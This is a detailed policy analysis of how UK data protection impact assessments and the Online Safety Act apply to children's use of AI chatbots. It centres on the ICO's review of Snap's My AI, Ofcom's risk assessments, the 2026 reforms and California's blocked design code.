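Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched one the next month. The ICO gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap writes its first DPIA |
| 27 February | Snap launches My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service |
| 13 April | Snap writes a second version |
| 19 April | Snap gives My AI to all UK users |
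| 19 May | Snap writes a third version, and the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May | Snap writes a fourth version and sends it to the ICO |
| 23 June | The ICO tells Snap that it is investigating |
| 6 October | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Snap sends a fifth version |
| 14 December | The ICO holds a hearing |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth version and closes the case |

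In the preliminary notice, the ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA. This would have effectively switched off the chatbot in the UK.

Snap sometimes gives new features to subscribers first, to see how its most engaged users respond. A staged launch normally limits harm because it reaches fewer people, but My AI's first users were unusually young. From 1 March to 18 April, about 35.5% of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. Among all of Snapchat's daily UK users, the share was about 14.5%, according to figures Snap supplied a year later.

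When the ICO informally asked Snap for the DPIA in May 2023, Snap replied that it was a "live document" and offered to answer the ICO's published questions about generative AI instead. Snap handed the DPIA over only after the ICO formally demanded it. It first blacked out parts of the three earlier versions, arguing that links to its internal resources could put its security at risk, and supplied full copies on 5 June.

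### What the first four versions lacked

The ICO provisionally found faults in all four parts that Article 35 requires. Snap had not properly described what it did with people's data. It did not explain how it used conversations to choose advertisements, how long it kept each kind of data, or whether it shared special category data with advertising partners. In the fourth version, instead of stating how many people used My AI, Snap wrote that its data science team had the latest numbers.

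When assessing necessity, Snap compared My AI with a search engine but did not consider how a chatbot might change what people disclose. It presented the risks in a short table of one-word ratings without giving reasons, and it left out the risks from advertising to teenagers and from using special category data on a large scale.

The safeguards had similar problems. Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds, but the two versions it wrote before the February and April launches included no extra measures for them. It also claimed that its policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking what users told My AI, without describing those policies. The first three versions relied on an in-app notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved that instruction to a support page without giving a reason, although it had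 evidence that users were sharing such information.

These findings stayed provisional. Snap had replaced all four versions by the time the ICO reached its decision, and the ICO ruled only on the fifth. It called the risk assessment in the early versions "cursory", but did not hold that they broke Article 35 or that Snap had launched My AI unlawfully.

### The "high" score that Snap called a mistake

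In each of the first four versions of its assessment, Snap rated the harm to 13- to 17-year-olds as probable and significant, and the overall risk as high. It then marked the risk as "accepted" and the residual risk as still high. The high residual risk meant Snap should have consulted the ICO, but it launched the chatbot without doing so.

Snap said the word was a mistake. A senior executive said in a witness statement that Snap had held meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 and concluded that the risk to children was medium. According to Snap, someone recorded this incorrectly in the first DPIA, and nobody noticed as the team carried the error into the next three versions. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's account and remarked that an important error had survived four rounds of a process Snap described as "careful, thorough and rigorous". It nevertheless accepted the explanation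 and found no breach of Article 36.

The explanation is plausible, because people copy tables from one version of a document to the next. But the ICO's cited evidence for the true score is the executive's statement, not a record from February 2023 containing the word "medium". If a company can correct its score this way after an investigation has begun, the written DPIA is a weak trigger for consultation. On the other hand, holding Snap to the word "high" would have punished what may have been a clerical error, and might have taught other companies never to write "high".

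The score also had commercial consequences. If Snap had consulted the ICO on 24 February, the ICO would have had until 21 April to give its advice, even without an extension for a complex case. By then Snap had already made My AI available to every UK user.

### The fifth version

Snap's fifth DPIA was much more detailed. Snap described each step of the processing separately for text and images, and listed what it sent to OpenAI, which supplied the model, and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. When a user's message suggested an interest in buying something, Microsoft received the message, the chatbot's reply and an identifier for the user, but could not use the identifier to build a profile. Snap kept most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account, and kept technical data about the conversations for up to 180 days. Employees could read conversations only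 with individual approval and for a short time, and Snap logged their access.

Snap identified seven risks:

- My AI might give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading replies.
- Users might share special category data or details of criminal offences.
- Someone might get access to conversations without permission.
- Teenagers might share too much or rely on My AI too heavily, including for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely.
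- Users who could not remove My AI from the top of their chat list might think it was using their data even if they never opened it.
- A user's approximate location, combined with their messages, might help someone identify and physically harm them.
- Users might give My AI information about other people.

For each risk, Snap gave a score before and after safeguards, explained its reasoning, and listed other measures it had considered and rejected. It then assessed the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds separately under each of the Code's fifteen standards. The ICO published scores for only four risks, three of which come from this separate assessment:

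| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see content unsuitable for their age, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data, or what its limits are | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling leads to harmful recommendations or advertising for vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
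| Users share special category data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

Snap's score for special category data is inconsistent with its other scores. It rated this risk as probable and significant, a combination it scored as high overall in two other cases, but scored it as medium here. Perhaps "probable" meant that users would probably share such data, not that harm would probably follow, but then Snap had not scored the likelihood of harm. The inconsistency matters because Snap recorded the same overall risk before and after its safeguards. If both had been high, it would have had to consult the ICO. The ICO repeated the scores without commenting on the inconsistency.

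The score for teenagers' understanding fell by two levels, largely because of clearer notices. The ICO mentions no evidence that teenagers read the notices or understood them better. It also did not publish Snap's scores for harmful replies in general or for emotional reliance, the scores most relevant to conversational harm.

Some safeguards did concern the conversation. Snap checked each reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found a match. Certain messages brought up vetted information and self-help resources instead of an ordinary reply. My AI also refused to write essays, and in the revised notice, Snap told teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer.

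### What the ICO did not decide

The ICO's decision covers only whether, as of 22 November 2023, Snap had met its duties to assess the risks and to consult. The ICO made no finding on whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. For example, it accepted that Snap had stated how long it kept conversations but did not decide whether keeping them that long was lawful.

It also did not assess Snap's legal grounds for using the data. Naming them was enough for the DPIA to pass. For special category data, Snap relied on explicit consent or, alternatively, substantial public interest. Snap also thought that the exemption for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary purposes in the *Data Protection Act 2018* applied, though it is far from obvious that this exemption fits a chatbot marketed internally as an "AI best friend".

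The ICO took the same approach to Snap's factual claims. Snap concluded that people were likely to be "more tentative" about what they told My AI than about what they typed into a traditional search service. The ICO said it had not determined whether this was reasonable, and treated the discussion as evidence that Snap had considered the question. Yet Snap also listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk in the same DPIA. The two statements might be compatible if teenagers behave differently from adults, but a reviewer should have asked Snap for evidence.

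The most important omission in the ICO's published decision is that it cites no test of what My AI said to teenagers. Snap kept a daily log of problems with the chatbot's responses from April to June 2023, but the ICO cited it only to show that My AI processed data on matters such as users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Parts of the decision are redacted, so the ICO may have looked at more than it published, but it did not give the quality of the replies as a reason for accepting the DPIA.

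### How much the duty achieved

The case is fairly good evidence that the duty can make a company think about conversational harm. Snap eventually produced a written assessment that covered harmful replies and emotional reliance, which a narrow reading of the law might have left out. It also added safeguards for teenagers, restored its warning about sensitive information in December 2023, and by February 2024 had given parents a way to turn My AI off. The ICO achieved this without having to prove that the chatbot had injured anyone. No other UK regulator had a comparable power over a chatbot at the time, because Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act were not yet in force.

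However, Snap did not have a DPIA that the ICO accepted until almost nine months after the first launch, and teenagers could use My AI throughout. Snap paid no fine. In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, the official who signed the decision, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said future enforcement could include fines. A competitor might instead have concluded that it could launch with a thin DPIA and improve it if the ICO asked.

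A more serious weakness is that the ICO mostly judged how thoroughly Snap had written its assessment. Even if My AI had given unsafe replies in one in ten conversations about self-harm, nothing in the ICO's published reasoning would clearly have led to a different result, as long as Snap had described the risk, scored it and listed its filters. The ICO announced that Snap had shown it had "implemented appropriate mitigations", but the decision establishes only that the safeguards existed, not how well they worked.

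The ICO can reasonably reply that Article 35 requires an assessment, not a safe product, and that other parts of the law deal with unfair or badly designed processing. It also promised to keep monitoring My AI. But its own guidance calls for an objective assessment of how likely each harm is, and a company cannot objectively rate the likelihood of harmful replies without testing the chatbot. The ICO could therefore have used its existing powers to ask Snap for test results, without deciding what a chatbot should tell a teenager.

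### When an assessment is legally inadequate

The ICO quoted a legal standard from the High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bridges*, the facial recognition case. The court held that an organisation writing a DPIA must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". An organisation fails this standard if it has clearly started from a "demonstrably false" basis or done the work in a way that is "clearly lacking". The case concerned the DPIA duty for law enforcement, which has the same requirements as Article 35.

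This standard leaves a company considerable freedom. A chatbot provider would fail it by assuming it had no child users when its own research showed thousands. It would probably also fail if it rated the likelihood of harmful replies about self-harm as remote without investigating. But a provider that ran a modest set of tests and interpreted the results optimistically might pass, even if a child psychologist would disagree with its conclusion.

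A careful DPIA can still fail in court. In *Bridges*, the High Court accepted the police force's DPIA, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because the force was mistaken about the right to private life. A provider takes a similar risk if it leaves harmful replies out of its DPIA because it thinks they have nothing to do with data processing. If a court disagreed, that mistake could undermine the whole risk assessment, however well the provider had covered everything else.

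### Fines and investigations since the Snap case

The ICO has since fined companies that had no assessment of the risks to children. In February 2026 it fined MediaLab.AI, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 and Reddit £14.47 million. It found that both had used under-13s' data without a lawful basis and lacked adequate age checks. Neither had carried out a DPIA on the risks to children during the period in question, and Reddit had not done one before January 2025.

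Neither case concerned a chatbot, and each involved several other breaches, so the fines do not show how much a company would be fined for a missing DPIA alone. They suggest that having a poor DPIA is safer for a company than having none. The ICO can prove fairly easily that a DPIA is missing, but to penalise a thin one it has to argue about how much detail was enough, and the company can rewrite it in the meantime.

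Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the ICO is formally investigating X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC over their processing of personal data in connection with the chatbot Grok and its potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. The ICO's investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Stan. Ofcom is investigating X separately.

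The Grok case could establish that harmful output falls within the data protection regulator's remit, but perhaps only for one kind of output. A sexualised picture of a real child is about that child, so the harm is directly linked to personal data. A finding that the companies broke the law would not settle whether giving dangerous dieting advice to a 14-year-old is also a data protection failure.

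### The ICO's supervision of AI developers

The ICO began a programme in 2025 to supervise the developers of foundation models, the large general models behind most chatbots. Stan reports that the ICO chose eleven companies based on their share of the UK market, their risk of breaking the rules, and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work with xAI because of the Grok investigation. On 8 October 2026 it announced that the other ten had changed their practices or promised to.

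The changes mostly concern what companies tell people about training. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives the examples of Anthropic's clearer privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and Apple's promise to add details about training data and safety measures to its documentation. The documents Apple will update include its legitimate interests assessment, which companies use to justify relying on that legal basis and which is separate from a DPIA.

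Jameson lists five topics in the expectations the ICO published with the announcement: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. Neither children nor DPIAs is a separate topic, though either may come up under another heading. The ten companies' commitments also include tougher assessments of their safeguards. But a provider looking for advice on assessing a chatbot's conversations with children would get little help from those five topics.

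According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO also accepted that developers face technical difficulties in complying with data protection law under current training practices, and said it was raising the problem with the government. For special category data, for example, Jameson points out that none of the conditions in Article 9 neatly fits model development, even though developers who collect data broadly are likely to pick up sensitive information. A DPIA that confidently names a condition for training in one line therefore probably conceals a problem.

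The ICO may examine children's conversations more directly in its next round of work. According to DIGIT, the ICO's priorities include the growing personalisation of general-purpose and companion chatbots, and it is researching this with the public.

### Whether developers publish their assessments

No major developer of a general-purpose chatbot appears to publish the DPIA for its consumer service. Even in Snap's case, the public can read the ICO's redacted description of the DPIA but not the DPIA itself. Parents, schools and researchers therefore cannot check whether a company considered a particular harm, or compare the score the company gave that harm with their own experience.

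Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing a full DPIA. It may describe security measures, and revealing the exact terms that trigger a filter would help people evade it. Lawyers may also worry that staff will write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read the assessment. But the ICO's decision shows that a useful version can be made public. The ICO blacked out user numbers, details of Snap's filters and parts of its instructions to the model, and left in the list of risks, several scores, the retention periods and most of the safeguards for teenagers. A provider could publish at least that much, along with its test results for each age group.

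### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer, who may be a data protection officer, an outside auditor or the ICO, should start with the riskiest entries and trace each score back to its evidence. An invented entry for a chatbot that accepts teenagers might read: "Unsuitable replies about self-harm. Likelihood: remote. Severity: significant. Safeguards: advanced filters and terms of use. Residual risk: low."

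The entry looks complete, but the provider has not mentioned any tests. The provider has also rated a harm that could lead to a child's death as only "significant". Terms of use do not change what the chatbot writes, and the provider has not explained how well the filters work.

A better entry might read: "We ran 600 new multi-turn tests with simulated 13- to 15-year-olds on the version we plan to launch. None produced an unsafe reply, so the failure rate is probably below 0.5%. At 0.5%, a child who discusses self-harm every two weeks would have a 12% chance of an unsafe reply in a year. We rate the likelihood as possible, the severity as severe and the residual risk as high. We will consult the ICO before launch." A reviewer can check every part of this entry, though a manager would be less happy to sign it.

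The table lists common failures in a chatbot DPIA. The most urgent are those that affect the residual risk, because correcting them may show that the provider was required to consult the ICO.

| Failure | How it shows in the document | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The provider wrote the DPIA after finishing the design | The date is days before launch, and no risk led to a change in the product | A list of design decisions that the assessment changed |
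| The description of the data is vague | "We process prompts to provide the service", with no retention periods or named recipients | The path of one child's message through the system |
| Teenagers are an afterthought | One row covers everyone aged 13 to 17, with the same safeguards as for adults | Separate scores and measures for each age group |
| Conversational harm is missing | Every risk concerns security, privacy notices or access to data | A scenario for each harm on the Code's Step 5 list |
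| The likelihood is a guess | "Remote" appears without a number of tests or a model version | All test results, including failed runs and long conversations |
| An average hides the children most at risk | The only figure is a failure rate per conversation | The yearly risk for children who raise the subject often |
| The safeguard does not address the harm | Encryption or deletion appears as the answer to dangerous advice | An explanation of what the safeguard changes for the child |
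| The safeguard no longer exists | The document describes a warning or setting that is not in the app | A check of the live product on a teenager's account |
| The scores are inconsistent | The same likelihood and severity lead to different levels of risk, or the sign-off page disagrees with the risk table | A recalculation of every score, with reasons for any exception |
| The residual risk falls without a reason | "High" becomes "medium" beside a list of policies | Evidence of how much each measure reduces the risk |
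| Consultation was a formality | The provider "considered users' views" but names no group, date or result | A record of what children, parents and specialists said, and what changed |
| The document is out of date | It names an old model or has no triggers for a review | The current model version and the results of tests on it |

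## What UK online safety law adds

A chatbot provider in the UK may have to carry out a second assessment under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. The Act requires certain online services to assess and reduce illegal content and content harmful to children. Because this assessment covers what children see, the provider doesn't first have to decide whether a harmful reply results from data processing. But the Act applies to only some chatbots, and its list of harmful content leaves out several ways a conversation can harm a child.

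### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Online Safety Act applies to user-to-user services, where people share content with each other; search services, which search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography. In its December 2025 explanation of the rules, Ofcom says the Act covers a chatbot that fits one of these definitions or is part of a service that does. A chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with it and not with each other, it does not search more than one website or database for its replies, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

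Most of the largest general-purpose chatbots can search the web, so the Online Safety Act probably applies to them at least in part. It probably does not apply to a homework app that uses another company's model without web search or a way to share chats. The same model could give a 14-year-old the same dangerous reply in both products, but only the chatbot's provider would have to assess that risk under the Act.

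This gap became obvious in early 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images. Ofcom investigated the social network X but decided in February not to investigate xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app. The research centre CREATe explains that not every chatbot meets the Act's definitions. The ICO, whose powers do not depend on those definitions, is investigating both companies.

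The Online Safety Act may not apply to every chatbot reply, even on a service it covers. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises the question of whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is "regulated content". The duties on user-to-user services mainly concern content from users, and Snap's My AI is not obviously a user of Snapchat. The duties on search services concern what people find in or through search results. Those duties apply fairly clearly when a child asks a chatbot for revision websites. But if the child writes that nobody likes them, the chatbot will probably answer without searching, and the provider could argue that its reply is not a search result. Ofcom's explanation suggests a broader view, but doesn't address this argument.

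### The children's access assessment and risk assessment

A provider in scope starts with a children's access assessment. It can conclude that children cannot use the service only if age checks normally keep them out. Otherwise, it considers whether a significant number of children use the service, or whether the service is of a kind likely to attract them. A popular chatbot is very likely to meet this test, given Ofcom's figures on how many children use chatbots. The test is close to the ICO's, so a provider can use much of the same evidence for both.

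If children are likely to use the service, the provider must write a children's risk assessment. The Act divides harmful content into three groups:

- **Primary priority content** is pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- **Priority content** includes bullying, abuse and hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances.
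- **Non-designated content** is anything else that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" in the UK.

Much of this content is legal. A blog post that praises extreme fasting may not break any criminal law, but a service covered by online safety law still has to assess the risk that children will see it.

Ofcom recommends a four-step process. The provider identifies which kinds of harmful content to assess, scores the risk of each, chooses and records its safeguards, and reports the results internally and keeps them under review. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom told technology companies in a presentation that this includes being specific to the service, reflecting its risks accurately and giving evidence for its judgements. The provider must also consult Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which describe the features that tend to make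 each harm more likely. Unlike Article 35, which requires only an assessment, the Act then requires proportionate safeguards.

Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment* (2025) gives existing services' deadlines as 16 April 2025 for the access assessment and 24 July 2025 for the risk assessment. A new service has three months to complete the access assessment and then, according to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026), another three months for the risk assessment. A new chatbot could therefore be available to children for almost six months before its provider had to finish the risk assessment, whereas a DPIA has to be ready before launch. If adding a chatbot to an established platform is a significant change, the provider must update its risk assessment before adding it.

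| | DPIA under the Children's Code | Children's risk assessment under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service within the Code processes personal data and children are likely to use it | Children are likely to use a user-to-user or search service |
| Timing | Before launch and before significant changes | Within three months of finding that children are likely to use the service, before significant changes, and with a review at least yearly |
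| Harms covered | Risks to children's rights and freedoms that arise from data processing | Content harmful to children, with a separate risk level for each kind |
| Evidence required | An objective assessment based on reasonable enquiry | A "suitable and sufficient" assessment, with evidence for each risk level |
| Who checks | The company's data protection officer, if it has one. The ICO can demand the DPIA, and must see it if a high risk remains | Ofcom, which can demand the record by legal notice |
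| Maximum penalty | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for a missing or inadequate DPIA. The higher limit of £17.5 million or 4% applies to breaches such as unfair use of data | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
| Publication | Not required | A summary, but only for "categorised" services, which Ofcom expects to include some of the most widely used social media and search services |

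The limit in each case is the higher of the two amounts. For a company with worldwide revenue of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £200 million for a bad DPIA and £1 billion for a bad children's risk assessment.

Providers have a reason to score their risks too low in a children's risk assessment, as they do in a DPIA. A higher score in the children's risk assessment can oblige a provider to adopt more safeguards from Ofcom's codes of practice, although it doesn't delay the launch.

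### The changes of 2026

On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would bring more AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports. Parliament then passed two Acts that let ministers change the online safety rules through regulations, without a new Act each time.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with illegal content. When its power to amend the Online Safety Act was still a proposed amendment to the Bill, the law firm CMS described the power as broad but limited to addressing harm from illegal AI-generated content. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* deals with children's access to services and features. Its section 70 added a power to the Online Safety Act, as section 214A, and section 71 required the government to report to Parliament on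 its progress towards using it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Growing up in the online world* in June 2026, after a consultation that received 116,211 responses. The report contains two main measures for chatbots. Services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships will have to exclude under-18s. General-purpose chatbots will stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are adults to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

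More than 90% of the parents and 66% of the children who responded to the consultation supported a minimum age for chatbots. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the government had other reasons to keep general-purpose chatbots open to children. Respondents ranked finding information and getting support for learning as the main benefits. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency that she would struggle without a chatbot.

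DSIT was much less definite about other harms. It accepted growing evidence that emotionally manipulative features put children at risk, but said only that it was "continuing to look carefully" at which features were most dangerous. It was also working with NHS England on how to protect children from harmful mental health advice without cutting them off from useful support. Some groups had asked for risk-based duties on AI chatbots, which could have required every provider to carry out something like a children's risk assessment. DSIT didn't adopt the suggestion, but listed it among matters to revisit.

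The government planned to put the first regulations, on a social media ban for under-16s, before Parliament by the end of 2026. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still gave spring 2027 as the expected date for them to take effect. The government promised further regulations within twelve months of the June statement, presumably including those on sexual features in chatbots.

On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use the Crime and Policing Act power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the closing date as 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. DCMS asks which services the rules should cover and what providers should have to do. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and AI agents. Once a service is fully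 in scope, its provider will have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk.

### What a duty on illegal content leaves out

The consultation's proposal would extend only the illegal content duties to chatbots that the law does not currently cover. The provider of a chatbot that searches the web would still have to carry out a children's risk assessment that includes legal content about self-harm and eating disorders. The provider of a standalone chatbot would not, unless ministers also extended the children's duties to standalone chatbots. The table applies the two sets of duties to invented replies to a 14-year-old, assuming that a chatbot's reply counts as regulated content.

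| Reply | All current duties, on a chatbot in scope | Illegal content duties alone |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a sexual image of a real child | Covered | Covered |
| Encourages a suicide attempt | Covered | Covered only if it meets the definition of a crime |
| Gives the child a starvation diet | Covered as instructions for behaviour linked to eating disorders | Not covered |
| Agrees that the child should hide thoughts of self-harm from their parents | Doubtful, because it does not encourage self-harm | Not covered |
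| Recommends mixing cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas | Doubtful, because it fits no named category | Not covered |
| Invents facts about contraception | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not covered |
| Begs the child every night not to leave | Doubtful, because the harm builds up through the relationship | Not covered |

Even the entry on suicide may not cover a chatbot's replies. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime only if the person intends to do so, and a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense. Under the Online Safety Act, the relevant state of mind for content from an automated tool is that of whoever controls the tool. A chatbot company will almost never intend a child to attempt suicide, so a lawyer could argue that even a plainly dangerous reply was not illegal content. DCMS lists content that encourages or assists suicide among the dangers it wants to address,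 so the regulations will need to deal with this problem.

**Legal but harmful advice** is the largest gap. A 14-year-old who asks how to lose ten kilograms in a month is far more likely to get diet advice that is harmful but legal than advice that is illegal. The June statement doesn't fill this gap, because its firm measures concern sexual content.

Emotional dependence is hard to cover in a law based on kinds of content, because it can develop without any single reply breaking a rule. Ofcom discussed this risk in its November paper on AI companions, but the proposed duties would not require providers to assess it. The current Act does tell providers of user-to-user services to consider features that affect how much children use the service, but the purpose is to assess the harm that content may do. A chatbot that was harmful only because a child couldn't stop using it would be hard to fit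 under that duty.

Misinformation is mostly legal, and the Act's named categories of content harmful to children don't include it. A provider in scope could treat dangerous medical errors as non-designated content if they presented a material risk of significant harm to enough children. That risk would be easier to show for a repeated error about overdoses than for a single wrong answer.

Until the law changes, the DPIA is therefore the main legal assessment in which a standalone chatbot's provider must consider these harms, and only if they arise from the provider's data processing.

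### Whether the assessments have changed what companies do

Ofcom has examined far more assessments under the Online Safety Act than the ICO has published decisions on DPIAs. In 2025 it demanded and received 104 records of illegal content and children's risk assessments. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports "notable issues" in how providers carried them out and recorded them. Ofcom asked providers to assess every kind of harmful content, better analyse the effects of their features, show that their safeguards work, use relevant evidence, and make someone responsible.

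Wiggin's *What can we learn* reports that 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible for online safety. Too many providers relied on users' self-declared ages, and some treated a lack of data as a sign that a harm was rare. Ofcom now expects a "negligible" score only where evidence shows that a harm is impossible or extremely unlikely on the service. It praised a video game company that recorded a high residual risk of illegal hate speech despite its moderation and user controls, because the service was large and received many reports about voice chat. The same reasoning applies to a popular chatbot, even if its failure rate is low.

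The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, thinks many of the scores are not credible. Its report *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) found that no platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in any of 34 children's risk assessments. Only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high score for suicide offences, and one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. The charity compares these scores with research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen such content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

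The charity campaigns for stricter regulation. A platform can properly give itself a low score if it has few child users or very good safeguards. That is unlikely to explain all 34 results, though, because Ofcom mostly asked for records from the largest or riskiest services and found their evidence for low scores weak. The charity also criticises Ofcom for relying on private discussions with companies instead of taking prompt enforcement action. It says Ofcom was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments, provided they met the legal standard. A chatbot company could easily do the same, which makes it more important for a regulator to ask for the test results behind the text.

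Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that the regulator told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all of them sent revised assessments or more information. Ofcom says Snapchat "materially" improved its illegal content assessment and that Snap must now adopt a broad range of safety measures as a result. Snap had already rewritten its DPIA for My AI under pressure from the ICO. In April 2026 Ofcom formally demanded more than 70 new assessments, covering 43 services, by the end of July.

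A better document does not necessarily make children safer. In October Ofcom published its first statutory report on the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence on the Act on 3 November (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), its chair, Baroness Keeley, said the report showed no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government developed the policy, replied that no change might be an achievement if harms were multiplying. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped design the approach, said that enforcement was only beginning. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft Bill, blamed Ofcom for interpreting its powers too narrowly.

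Wright may be correct, but nobody can tell from a single trend what would have happened without the Act. So far, there is good evidence that a regulator can make companies rewrite their assessments, but little that the rewriting has reduced harm. None of this evidence is specific to chatbots.

### Whether a provider needs both assessments

The argument for relying on online safety law instead of the DPIA is that Ofcom's assessment addresses the right problem. Woods told the committee that online services are not neutral, because companies control the design choices that influence content and behaviour. She therefore considers it reasonable to hold companies responsible for those choices. Wright argued for broad duties rather than lists of rules, because such lists go out of date almost as soon as they are written. Ofcom can also impose larger fines than the ICO, and it demands assessments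 in large numbers. A single assessment would save providers work and stop them treating a harmful reply as a privacy problem.

Woods and Wright were defending the Online Safety Act against calls to replace it, and neither proposed abolishing the DPIA. Woods said that the Act "could never have been a silver bullet" because it deals with one part of the market. Removing the DPIA now would leave the provider of a standalone chatbot with no assessment of legal but harmful replies. Even if the Act applied to every chatbot, a children's risk assessment would not normally cover whether the provider should keep a child's disclosure for 18 months or train a model on it.

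5Rights Foundation, which wants the Code in primary legislation, is the clearest supporter of keeping it alongside the Online Safety Act. The government has said it will build on the Act by "layering up protections for children, not replacing them", although it was not discussing DPIAs.

Keeping both assessments is better, even though it means more paperwork. The better reform would be to extend the children's risk assessment to every chatbot that children are likely to use, so that the DPIA would no longer have to cover dangerous advice unconnected with a child's data. Providers could reduce duplication by using one set of multi-turn test results in both documents. They would still have to score the risks separately, because the ICO and Ofcom ask different questions. If a provider told Ofcom that its chatbot posed a high risk of promoting self-harm but told the ICO that the same replies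 posed a low risk, it should be able to explain the difference.

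## How other laws and proposals have rewritten the duty

In 2022 California copied the UK's impact assessment into state law and made harmful content an explicit part of it. Federal courts blocked the duty before any company had to comply, because it would have required companies to give the state their opinions on which speech could harm children. Anyone drafting a similar duty in the United States has to avoid the same problem. Legislators elsewhere have more freedom, but most laws written for chatbots so far set rules of conduct instead of requiring an assessment.

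### California's assessment and the First Amendment

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act protects under-18s and includes versions of many of the UK standards, such as high privacy by default. A business would have had to complete a DPIA before offering a service that children were likely to use. It would have had to record any risk of "material detriment to children" from how it managed data, and make a timed plan to reduce or remove that risk before children got access. The state attorney general could demand a copy of the DPIA. The penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent breach and $7,500 for an intentional one. A chatbot provider could in theory owe $2.5 billion for a negligent breach that affected 1 million children in the state.

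The DPIA had to address eight questions, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). The table combines the two questions about harmful contacts and adds invented chatbot examples.

| What the DPIA had to consider | Example from a chatbot | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the design could expose children to harmful content | It gives a child a starvation diet | About content |
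| Whether the design could lead to harmful contacts, or let someone exploit a child (two questions) | Its shared chats let a stranger message a child | About content |
| Whether the design could let children witness, join in or suffer harmful conduct | It writes insults for a child to send | About content |
| Whether the algorithms could harm children | Its training rewards replies that flatter them | Not classified |
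| Whether targeted advertising could harm children | It shows a diet advert after a chat about weight | About content |
| Whether and how design features extend use | It ends every reply with a question | Left open |
| Whether, how and why the service collects sensitive data | Its memory stores a child's medication | Left open |

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. It argued that the Act violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, including the right not to speak. California replied that the DPIA was about data and that the reports would stay confidential. The court held that forcing a company to state an opinion can violate the First Amendment even if only the government reads it.

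The state also argued that a company could assess a child's exposure to harmful material without deciding what was harmful. It gave the example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for school, after which profiling might bring up more material on the subject. The court pointed out that the company couldn't call this a risk without first deciding which material about eating disorders harms children. Because the company then had to reduce the risk, the state was in effect using the company as a censor.

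The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. It suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary filters, educate parents and children, or enforce existing criminal law. It concluded that the DPIA duty probably failed the test for every business it covered.

California's DPIA was unconstitutional because of the questions that would have made it good at catching conversational harm. The UK list of harms has the same features, and would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason if a US state copied it.

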